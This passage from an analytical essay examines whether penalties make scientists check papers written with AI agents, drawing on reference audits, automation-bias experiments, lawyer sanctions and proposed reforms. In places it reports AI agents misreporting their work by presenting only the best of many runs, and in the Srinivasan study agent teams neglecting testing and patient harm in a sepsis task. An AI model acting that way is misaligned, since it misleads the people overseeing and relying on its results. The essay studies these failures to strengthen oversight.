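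The estimate from Russinovich and colleagues is the highest, even though they counted a paper only if it had two fake references. They also treated a reference as fake if the cited paper was real but its author list was largely wrong. *GhostCite* would accept such a reference because it compares only titles. An author who looked up the cited paper would notice either fault.

Hallucinated references were still increasing in the latest data. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE TS conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread over seven publications.

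Authors also miss fake references when they revise a paper, which they normally do between the preprint and the journal version, often after comments from reviewers. Yin and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Cost is now a poor excuse for not checking a paper. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each and have released their software. Authors who still skip such a cheap check are probably not weighing the risk at all.

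### Larger teams and better-known authors

Yin and colleagues found much higher rates of hallucinated references in papers with one or a few authors than in papers with many. If coauthors leave the checking to one another, as in the game described earlier, errors should instead survive more often in larger teams.

One possible reason is that people can notice a fake reference without deliberately checking for it. When ten people read a draft, one may know the topic well enough to wonder why they have never heard of a cited paper. Familiarity with the topic wouldn't help them spot a smoothed curve, which looks fine to anyone who hasn't opened the data. Larger teams may also rely less on AI to write their papers.

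Hallucinated references are more common in papers by less experienced authors. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without them. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. People with more reputation to lose may check more carefully, but newcomers also tend to adopt AI tools sooner, and they know the literature less well, so they would let more fake references through even if everyone feared a retraction equally. Jin and colleagues' finding that eminent authors lose little from a retraction is another reason to doubt that fear explains the difference.

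Prestige offers only limited protection. Russinovich and colleagues found likely fakes in award-winning papers. In biomedicine, Yin and colleagues found markedly fewer in the most influential tenth of journals and more in the least influential tenth, but no clear pattern in between.

Rates of hallucinated references are highest in the social sciences and computer science. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The differences between fields may therefore reflect how much researchers use AI more than how carefully they check its output.

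Contaldi (2026) compared arXiv submissions in the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, excluding papers listed under computer science. Single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics, while papers with several authors rose by 33% and 13%. Experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements, had no shift toward single authorship. Contaldi links the change to the capable agents released in late 2025, though submission counts can't show which papers an agent worked on. If the link is real, more papers now have only one person who could catch a mistake.

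### Papers without a fake reference

Most papers contain no detectable fake, but this doesn't mean that most authors check. Some didn't use AI for their references, and others used an AI that got them all right. The share of papers with a fake in print is roughly

a × h × m

where a is the share of papers whose references came from an AI, h is the chance that the AI's list contains a fake, and m is the chance that the authors miss it.

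At the conferences Sakai and colleagues studied, 2.59% of papers in 2025 contained a fake reference. Suppose that AI supplied the reference lists for half of the papers. If 8% of those lists contained a fake, the rate Zhang and colleagues found for Codex, authors missed 65% of the faulty lists. If 36% did, the rate for Claude Code, authors missed 14%. Both rates come from agents writing whole papers in 2026, so they are only rough guides to the tools authors used in 2025. The 2.59% figure could therefore come from authors who seldom check their references or from authors who usually do.

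Tests of AI models working without human help suggest that somebody is removing many fake references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3–13% of the web addresses these systems cited were hallucinated. If an AI invented even 3% of its references independently, about 70% of 40-item lists would contain at least one fake. Far fewer published papers contain one, so either few authors take whole lists from an AI, or those who do usually remove the fakes before publication.

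Fake references may also become rarer without more checking by authors, as AI search tools improve. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline saying that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". A blog post, *Is the fake citation problem a solved problem*, calls the technical problem solved but predicts that people will keep making the mistake. Journals can also check references for authors. The *Science* journals use software to do this and had found no fakes in their published papers, according to a spokesperson quoted by 李 and 梅.

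It is too early to tell whether arXiv's one-year ban, announced in May 2026, has made authors more careful. Yin and colleagues' data end in August 2025, Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026, and *Testing Our Foundations* uses data up to 1 April. A fall in fakes after May could come from the ban or from better tools. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing arXiv with an archive that has no such ban, using the difference-in-differences method from the studies of retraction.

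Another measure would be to count real papers cited for claims they don't make. These citations should also become rarer if authors have started opening the papers they cite, but probably won't if the only change is better tools.

### What researchers say they do

The *GhostCite* survey provides the most direct evidence on checking. Of its 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) said they paste in reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) cited, without reading them, papers an AI had suggested, although 31 said they came across hallucinated references often or very often.

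Nearly everyone in the survey held authors responsible for the accuracy of references, and about three-quarters called hallucinated references a major problem or a crisis. Many of them evidently accept this responsibility but still don't check. This is a problem for the argument, which depends on responsibility changing what people do.

Reviewers don't make up for authors' failure to check. Of the 30 respondents who had reviewed papers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

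The sample is small and may not be typical. Most respondents got their entries from Google Scholar's citation button, which usually gives a real paper, so pasting one in unchecked is less reckless than it sounds. But people tend to understate their bad habits in surveys, so the share who cite papers they haven't read may be higher than 17%. The survey didn't cover supervising agents or checking data and code.

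### What signers of agents' papers declare

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as first author and allowed human coauthors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 of them as incomplete, without review. Three AI reviewers assessed each of the other 253, a human expert also read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

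A fifth of the submissions failed a requirement that a person could have checked in minutes. Some signers may have been trying out an agent and had little interest in publishing, since few citations or jobs depended on the result. Most of the papers were also in fields where checking should be relatively easy. *Science or Slop?* (2026) counts 178 of 247 submissions in computer and data science, where the signer can usually rerun the work on a computer.

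Every submission had to include a checklist describing how much of the research the AI had done and at which stages, which is more than most journals ask for. But the amount of AI involvement is a poor measure of human checking, because a human who did 5% of the work could have spent that time inspecting the raw output or choosing a title.

Authors elsewhere describe their part in a sentence or two. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) sorts the details in such statements into categories, with separate ones for human oversight and responsibility. The distinction is useful because an author who writes that they "retain full responsibility for the entire content" accepts blame for errors but doesn't claim to have checked for them.

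Statements about oversight are more informative but still vague. *The Agentic Scientist* mentions "thorough human verification" of its conference paper. An agent did most of the work on Contaldi's study of arXiv. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote a complete draft in under four hours, while Contaldi sent it about 60 messages. According to the acknowledgments, Contaldi chose the questions, "reviewed the analysis" and is responsible for the content. Readers can't tell whether that review involved rerunning the code or just reading the results.

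### Is this rubber-stamping?

A fake reference doesn't necessarily mean that the authors left the research unchecked. A biologist might check every measurement in an experiment, then let a chatbot format the bibliography just before the deadline without checking the references.

This excuse is weaker when an agent did the whole project, because the same system produced the references and the results. By Sanders's reasoning, a signer who didn't check the references probably didn't check the logs either. Counts of fake references therefore give a rough lower limit on how many of these signers signed without checking, but the audits don't separate papers made by agents from papers whose authors used a chatbot for the wording.

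Many supervising scientists probably sign results they haven't examined, since four in ten of the surveyed researchers skip a much easier check. There is little basis for saying that most do. The frequency wouldn't be hard to measure, because the software that runs an agent could record which of the agent's files the signer opened before submitting the paper, and for how long.

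## Whether being answerable makes people check a machine

The argument's third premise is that fear of a loss makes people check. This is hard to test on human coauthors because their checks leave no trace, but people who supervise machines are easier to observe. Since the 1990s, psychologists have given people unreliable automated aids and varied what they were held accountable for. Since 2023, judges have punished lawyers for signing court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented, which is probably the closest thing to a field test.

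### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people show this bias with AI as well as with older systems, such as those in aviation, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how strong the bias can be. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid was sometimes wrong and the gauges were always accurate.

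Out of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although other information on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

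The students underrated the aid. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Scientists may therefore know that agents make mistakes and still not open the files. Relying on the aid was reasonable overall, since the students who had it handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

A scientist who signs off on a number that doesn't match the logs makes the same kind of error as a student who followed a wrong instruction. Missing a failed run because the agent didn't report it is more like a student missing an unannounced event.

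### Answerable for what?

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who had nothing to justify. Having to answer for their speed or for how well they tracked the target did not have this effect.

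A retraction for a false result makes scientists answer for accuracy, so this experiment supports the premise. arXiv's ban makes them answer only for visible traces of AI. The experiment is less encouraging about the ban, because students who had to justify their tracking did not become better at catching the aid's mistakes.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights with similar traps, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. This could mean accountability works only when people feel accountable, or that conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Like pilots, scientists are professionals with their own habits, so the pilots may be the better guide to how scientists would react to a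 new penalty.

A smaller experiment is more favourable to accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes unless they were held accountable, so accountability seems to have helped more when the aid was less reliable.

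Retractions hold scientists accountable for the result, whether or not they followed a sensible procedure. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared accountability for results with accountability for reasoning among more than a thousand people who made forecasts for ten months without a machine. Those accountable for results were more accurate, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters can learn from earlier mistakes during a ten-month tournament, whereas a scientist whose paper takes eight years to be retracted has put their name on many others by then.

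People also have to feel that they could decide the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched over a simulated delivery drone and chose how to rescue it from ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, but an AI system could block some of them, so each person had six, four, two or one to choose from. Everyone's drone crashed at least once. People with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

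Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. A scientist who only has to approve a finished paper is in a similar position to the participants who had one action. The scientist could open the logs or refuse to sign, but may not think of these as real options. A penalty is also a weak motive for someone who doesn't feel responsible.

### Paying people to be right

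Newer experiments use money instead of interviews, and the AI is usually a chatbot. The largest improvement comes from an experiment by Shaw and Nave, who gave people reasoning puzzles and an assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, 450 people took part. Half earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

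When the assistant was wrong, the paid group answered 45.5% of puzzles correctly, compared with 30.7% for the others, and rejected its wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%. Payment and feedback raised accuracy even more when people had no assistant, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so they seem to have made people think harder in general. Even with payment and feedback, people whose assistant was wrong did only slightly better than unpaid people without an assistant.

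The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Scientists who sign papers have a lot at stake but get almost no feedback, since most errors are never discovered. If the result came mostly from the feedback, the threat of retraction would have much less effect than the 20 cents did here.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without immediate feedback. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 participants, some won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. The table shows the results of that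 experiment.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, participants consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without it, and answered somewhat more questions correctly. They still did much worse than people who had no chatbot. Someone who didn't know the answer and had 10 cents to lose should have declined to answer, but few people with access to the chatbot did.

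An earlier experiment in the series suggests why. Participants rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 without the chatbot or any stakes, and at 76 with the chatbot. Adding stakes made no significant difference. In the checking condition, the value of a check depends on e, the chance that the paper contains an error. A signer has to guess e, and if a fluent draft leads them to guess far too low, even a severe penalty will seem irrelevant.

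In two other experiments, higher stakes made no difference or made things worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

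Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of imaginary creatures, with AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group had £4.50 at risk and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other had £1.50 at risk and read that it was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (a small to medium effect, r = 0.27). With so few participants the result may not hold up, but it is a reminder that people can spend longer on a decision without checking it.

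### Effort, skill and being watched

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study were more sensitive to effort than to the bonus. They marked fewer entries as wrong when they had to supply the right figure for each one, so the effort of a repair, r in the checking condition, seems to have affected whether they reported an error at all. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct entries. For a signer, a repair can mean rerunning weeks of experiments, which is a much stronger reason not to notice a problem than having to type a number.

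How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A research agent that reports a real number from the wrong experiment makes the second type of error, but a scientist may have to search thousands of files to find it, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had a single table to check. People who disliked AI were also better at finding its errors, so enthusiasts for research agents may be among the worst people to supervise them.

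Accountability can also change how much people use AI without making them better at judging it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who learned that a researcher would review their use of AI followed its recommendations less often and gave less accurate answers, even though they had the same financial incentive to be right. A scientist worried about looking dependent on an agent might use it less, or say less about using it, without opening any more of its files.

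Nearly all of these participants were students or people recruited online, with little money at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that much of the strong evidence for automation bias in the studies it covers came from people with no expertise or stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, which would support the case for a penalty.

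On balance, accountability and incentives seem to make people somewhat better at resisting a machine's mistakes, especially when they must answer for accuracy or get quick feedback. But people still remain far from reliable. Experiments can't ethically threaten to end someone's career, so the threat of a loss that large, which lawyers do face, could still work much better.

### Lawyers who sign what an AI drafted

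Court filings cite earlier decisions to support the client's case, and chatbots sometimes invent those decisions. A lawyer who signs a filing with an invented decision runs a greater risk of being caught and penalized than a scientist who signs a paper with an invented reference. The opposing side has a paid lawyer with a strong reason to look up each case, and the judge can impose a penalty within weeks. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs most kinds of filing also certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it, which is a more definite promise than the ICMJE's conditions require of a coauthor.

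An error can come to light quickly, as it did in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of the state's prisons. According to the ruling, they filed a motion on 12 May with four lawyers' names in the signature block. On 15 May, the opposing side told the judge that citations in that motion and another appeared to be fabricated.

ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that Matthew Reeves added five cases invented by ChatGPT to drafts by William Cranford. William Lunsford led the practice group. Judge Anna Manasco removed all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar, which can take away a lawyer's licence. Cranford and Lunsford therefore lost their place on the case and part of their reputation over citations that Reeves had obtained.

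The judge also made the lawyers show the order to all their current clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, according to Legal AI Governance, a site that tracks such cases. A retraction notice, by contrast, may go unread and often names nobody. The order specifies who did what, so readers have less need to guess how to divide the blame.

Butler Snow escaped a penalty, partly because it had adopted an AI policy in 2023 that required written approval and independent verification. The lawyers had not followed it. The firm had also issued warnings, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). Nobody looked up the cases, even though the lawyers were required to check, had a professional duty to be accurate and faced an opponent likely to catch them.

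In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms shared the work on a brief and the penalty. According to the Central District of California's order (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline the brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. This is a real example of the problem in the game described earlier, where each member of a team can leave the checking to somebody else.

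The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, threw out the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with each liable for the whole sum if the other didn't pay. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, and called the episode "a collective debacle", according to ABA Journal. K&L Gates was punished for research that another firm's lawyer had generated, but the lawyers who failed to check it lost little directly. The payment was probably a minor expense for two large firms.

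### Have the penalties reduced the number of fakes?

Judge Manasco rejected fines because she thought they had failed. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, of court decisions involving material that an AI made up. It listed 234 decisions when EDRM wrote about the Alabama case in late July 2025.

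The count reached 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,545 by early June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The most recent figure, reported by the legal technology company Vaquill, is 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
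|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | 234 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.1 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Decisions kept entering the database at a rising rate in the ten months after the harsh ruling in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The rate has stopped rising since June 2026, which could be an early sign that lawyers are taking more care. It could also reflect quiet summer months in the courts, better AI tools or a limit on how many cases Charlotin can process.

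The totals are a poor measure of checking. According to beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin describes the database as tracking decisions, which are necessarily fewer than all the fake citations in court filings. The count rises if judges and opponents get better at spotting fakes, even if lawyers are checking more. It also rises if more lawyers use AI, even if each is as careful as before. The database doesn't include fakes that lawyers found and removed before filing.

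Better tools would lower the count even if lawyers checked no more carefully, though even specialised tools are not yet safe to trust. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. If lawyers had signed everything such systems produced without checking it, courts would surely have seen many more fakes than they have. Many lawyers probably check the output, or use AI only for other tasks.

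The database also includes people who represent themselves. They can be fined, but have no licence or legal career to lose. Stanford CIS, a research centre, left them out of its analysis of which American lawyers file these briefs. They could serve as a comparison group, because better tools and closer scrutiny should affect them too. If the threat of professional ruin makes lawyers check, cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than cases involving people representing themselves. The comparison would be imperfect because lawyers also have better software, but it would be more informative than the total number of cases.

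Without such evidence, we can't easily tell whether severe penalties do enough good to justify the harm to the people punished. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, ask whether sanctions like those in Alabama are justified when invented citations typically do little harm to the outcome of a case. They want courts to distinguish reckless lawyers from those who made an honest mistake. A harsh penalty for a small harm is easiest to defend if it deters others, and the growing count is not evidence of deterrence.

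### Why scientists have less reason to check

In court, some lawyers skip a quick check even when an error is likely to be found and the consequences could be severe. Looking up the cases in a brief might take an hour, and a lawyer who cites a fake case against an alert opponent probably has a large chance of being blamed for it. Those who didn't check presumably either didn't weigh the effort against the risk or were so sure of the citations that the risk seemed close to zero. A heavier penalty would do little to make either group check unless something reminded them of it before they signed.

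The threat may still work on most lawyers, because a couple of thousand decisions are few compared with all the filings courts receive. Charlotin's database doesn't count clean filings, so it can't show whether lawyers miss fake citations more or less often than the scientists whose papers were audited.

Still, scientists probably feel the threat less than lawyers do, on average. Journals retract few of the papers that deserve it, and often take years to do so. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid volunteers who gain nothing by finding a fake. Few papers, apart from those with famous or contested results, face anyone like an opposing lawyer, whose client benefits when errors are exposed.

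The comparison with lawyers also covers only the kind of error that is easiest to detect. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and the lawyer who cited it has no good excuse. A scientist whose agent reported only its best analysis is much harder to catch, and could honestly claim not to have known. The threat of penalties didn't make Butler Snow's lawyers look up five cases, and it is much weaker for a scientist deciding whether to spend a day reading the agent's logs.

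## Changes that would make signers check more

Threatening signers with a bigger loss is one way to make checking worthwhile. Reformers could also change other terms in the checking condition. They could raise p, the chance of blame for a missed error, or lower either c, the burden of checking, or r, the burden of correcting an error. Other proposals change who gets blamed. Most of these ideas are older than research agents, and few have been properly tested, even on human research.

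### Random audits

Tax authorities examine a random few returns and rely on the fear of an audit to deter everyone else. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated this approach with 100 laboratories. Those that published most were the most likely to produce new laboratories, which copied their habits. Careless laboratories published faster, so carelessness spread. In 99.8% of simulations without audits, quality fell until laboratories accepted two-thirds of the false hypotheses they tested. When auditors examined 1.94% of papers, this happened in 5% of simulations.

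The audits didn't need to punish anyone to work. At a slightly lower audit rate, they prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations when they closed the worst laboratories, and in 90% when they closed none. They worked because audited laboratories, and others connected to them, took more care afterwards. But Barnett and colleagues built this response into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence that audits make people careful. Without the response, audits had almost no effect. Audits at this rate also failed whenever laboratories started out careless, which Barnett and colleagues admit may be the real situation.

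The checking condition gives another rough estimate of how many audits would be enough. In the earlier example, a 20-hour check is worthwhile if the chance of blame is above about 12%, but for an average false paper that chance is perhaps 10% at most. If auditors caught 78% of errors, as Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did with logs and code, they could raise the chance from 10% to 12% by auditing 3% of agent-made papers. If the chance is only 2% now, they would have to audit about 13%.

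Human auditors are expensive. Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, far more than some agents charge to write one. (They also assume that one auditor handles ten papers a month, which would make the cost a tenth of that.)

*Addressing researcher fraud* raises two other objections to audits. An audit usually comes too late to correct how the research was done, and most academics have never carried out one, so their reports would look more like peer review. The delay matters less for deterrence, since signers only have to expect an audit to have a reason to check. The inexperience is more serious, because an auditor who reads only the paper will miss most of what agents get wrong.

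Barnett and colleagues mention that Science Foundation Ireland introduced random audits of laboratories, and Liu (2022), in *An External Regulatory Perspective on Research Integrity*, describes random inspections of state-funded projects in China. Barnett and colleagues want a pilot study of five to ten laboratories to see how researchers react to random audits.

### Depositing logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every agent-made paper. Mo (2026) agrees in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, arguing that because an agent has no reputation to lose, automatic records of its work should serve as a "technical substitute for social accountability". No major journal required such records when she wrote.

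A deposit requirement would raise p, because critics could discover that an agent had run 20 versions and reported one. It could also lower c if the records were well organised. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent whose records can be added to but not altered. The records link each claim to its evidence, and a single command regenerates all the reported numbers without using AI. A signer could run that command quickly, but if the code were flawed, it would reproduce the flawed result.

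Good records also seem to help AI auditors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an auditor that used the system's own structured records to find corrupted claims had an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of accusations that were right. Scores were lower for the records of two other agents, but a different auditing agent checked those, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

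Mo concedes that logging costs money, raises privacy problems and could disadvantage small research groups. A more basic objection is that nobody may read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes the neglect of log analysis to its cost and to "too little accountability for skipping it". Requiring logs to be deposited would do little about either problem unless somebody also audited them.

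Signers could also edit the logs to hide a fault. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the data leakage they had planted in some projects to test their auditor. One remedy is to seal each record when the agent creates it, as *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) does with version control and digital fingerprints of the files.

### AI reviewers as a first check

Checking a paper is much less work for a signer if other agents examine it first, but more agents don't necessarily add scrutiny. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases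 while costing no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two of the other four models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

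Srinivasan and colleagues found that critique did not reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everybody. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system was no more successful. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a document of safety requirements that the manager wrote before the work began.

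These teams resemble the human coauthors who each leave the checking to someone else. The comparison has limits, because the agents were weighing two conflicting goals. A number that doesn't match the logs is wrong, and may be easier for a reviewer to catch. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Still, a signer who uses a team of agents would do well to put one of them in charge of verifying the finished paper, with access to every file, before adding more reviewers.

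*CrossAudit* (2026) warns that an AI reviewer trained on data similar to that of the agent it reviews may have the same blind spots, and proposes using an auditor from a different company. Mo objects that an AI verifier needs verifying too, so a human eventually has to judge. The experiments on automation bias suggest that signers may also accept the reviewer's approval as readily as they would have accepted the paper.

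### A named guarantor

Naming one responsible person is an old proposal for human authors. According to *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms*, Rennie and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s that authors be replaced with contributors, who would answer for their own part of the work. Guarantors would also oversee the whole work and double-check its integrity. Mo proposes that each paper specify which human is responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes who did the work, who verified it and who is responsible for it.

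*The Lancet* adopted a strict version after the Surgisphere scandal. According to FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*, more than one author of a paper based on a large real-world dataset must have directly accessed and verified the data, and the paper must name them. If Mehra and his coauthors had answered honestly under this rule, Surgisphere's refusal to share its data would have stopped their paper before publication. Scientists had mixed reactions to the change, according to Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*. If journals applied the same rule to papers made by AI agents, a scientist working alone with an agent would have to find a second person to access and verify the data.

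A guarantor's statement can easily become another form that people sign without reading. *Clinical characteristics and Co-morbidities among patients admitted with COVID-19* and *Pharmacists self-perceived role competence in prevention and containment of COVID-19* both have a section headed "Guarantor" with the same stock definition, that the guarantor accepts full responsibility, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. Neither section names anyone. The first paper even includes the form's instruction to specify what each author contributed. Presumably nobody at the journals and none of the authors read these sections closely.

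Journals could make the statement harder to sign without checking the paper by requiring specific claims that could be proved false. A guarantor could list the files they opened, the experiments they reran and the numbers they traced to their source. The software that runs the agent could confirm some of this. A guarantor who invented the list would be lying, which is harder to excuse than carelessness. The list would also help honest signers if an error is found later, since readers could see that they had checked and missed something difficult.

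### Admitting an error

Authors who report their own errors seem to lose few citations, but they can't count on this. Journals and funders could promise not to penalise anyone who reports an honest error before others raise it. Journals can also retract a paper and republish a corrected version, so the authors keep the publication.

The University of Bern's *ERROR* project goes further and pays investigators to find errors in papers, with more money for more serious errors. It copies the bounties that technology companies offer for software bugs. Authors who agree to have their papers examined are rewarded too, and their bonus depends on the extent of the errors found, according to The Publication Plan (2024). But because authors have to agree, as The Transmitter notes, those with something to hide can decline. Paying to examine every agent's paper this way would also be expensive, and the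 project has concentrated on highly cited papers.

A promise of no penalty could also encourage people to publish first and check later. A postdoc might sign an unchecked paper, get a job partly because of it, and correct it afterwards without being penalized. The promise would be safer if it covered only signers who had recorded a reasonable check before publication.

### Heavier bans and stricter caps

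If the loss in the earlier example were 2,000 hours instead of 1,000, checking would be worthwhile once the chance of blame reached about 6%, rather than 12%. But signers may not take a penalty seriously if institutions rarely impose it. The US Office of Research Integrity reported only two misconduct cases in 2025 (Travis, *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*).

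Longer bans than arXiv's, applied to every listed author, would hurt junior scientists most. A two-year ban could cover a postdoc's entire contract, while an eminent professor, whom readers already tend to blame less, could wait it out. An honest statistician might refuse to join a team whose chemistry they couldn't check. More scientists might also work alone with AI agents, leaving fewer people to notice mistakes.

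Heavier bans also give people more reason to hide an error they find after publication. A journal or archive could reduce this problem by not banning whoever reports the error first. It could also make bans fairer by reserving the longest ones for the guarantor, the author who takes responsibility for the whole paper.

A cap on papers would instead leave more time for each one. But Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can get around arXiv's cap by rotating submitters, just as honest coauthors can. Counting every signature would close this loophole but would punish members of large collaborations, who legitimately sign dozens of papers a year. A limit on how many papers one person may guarantee seems fairer. In the earlier example, the limit would have to be at most about 13 papers a year.

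Avasthi would rather have no cap. She proposes that arXiv quickly post papers whose claims link to data, code and a record of what the AI did, and look more closely at papers without those links. She thinks convincing records would be hard to fake on a large scale. Faking them may get easier as agents improve, but her proposal would still reward scientists for keeping records that others could check.

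### Signers outside academic careers

Reputation matters less to people who don't need an academic career. A company employee's promotion may depend on a product launch, and a one-time author has no earlier papers that could lose citations. The table shows how each proposal might affect a signer who cares little about academic standing.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | Likely effect on this signer |
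|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Chance of exposure | Small, unless failing one costs money or blocks a paper |
| Deposit of logs and code | Chance of exposure, cost of checking | Useful if the journal examines them before accepting the paper |
| AI reviewers | Cost of checking | Useful if the journal runs them and can reject the paper |
| Named guarantor | Who is blamed | Small, unless an outsider must verify the data |
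| Penalty-free correction | Cost of admitting an error | Small, though a cash reward could help |
| Longer bans on all authors | Size of the loss | Almost none on a one-time author |
| Cap on papers | Number of papers signed | Fewer unchecked papers, but no reason to check each one |

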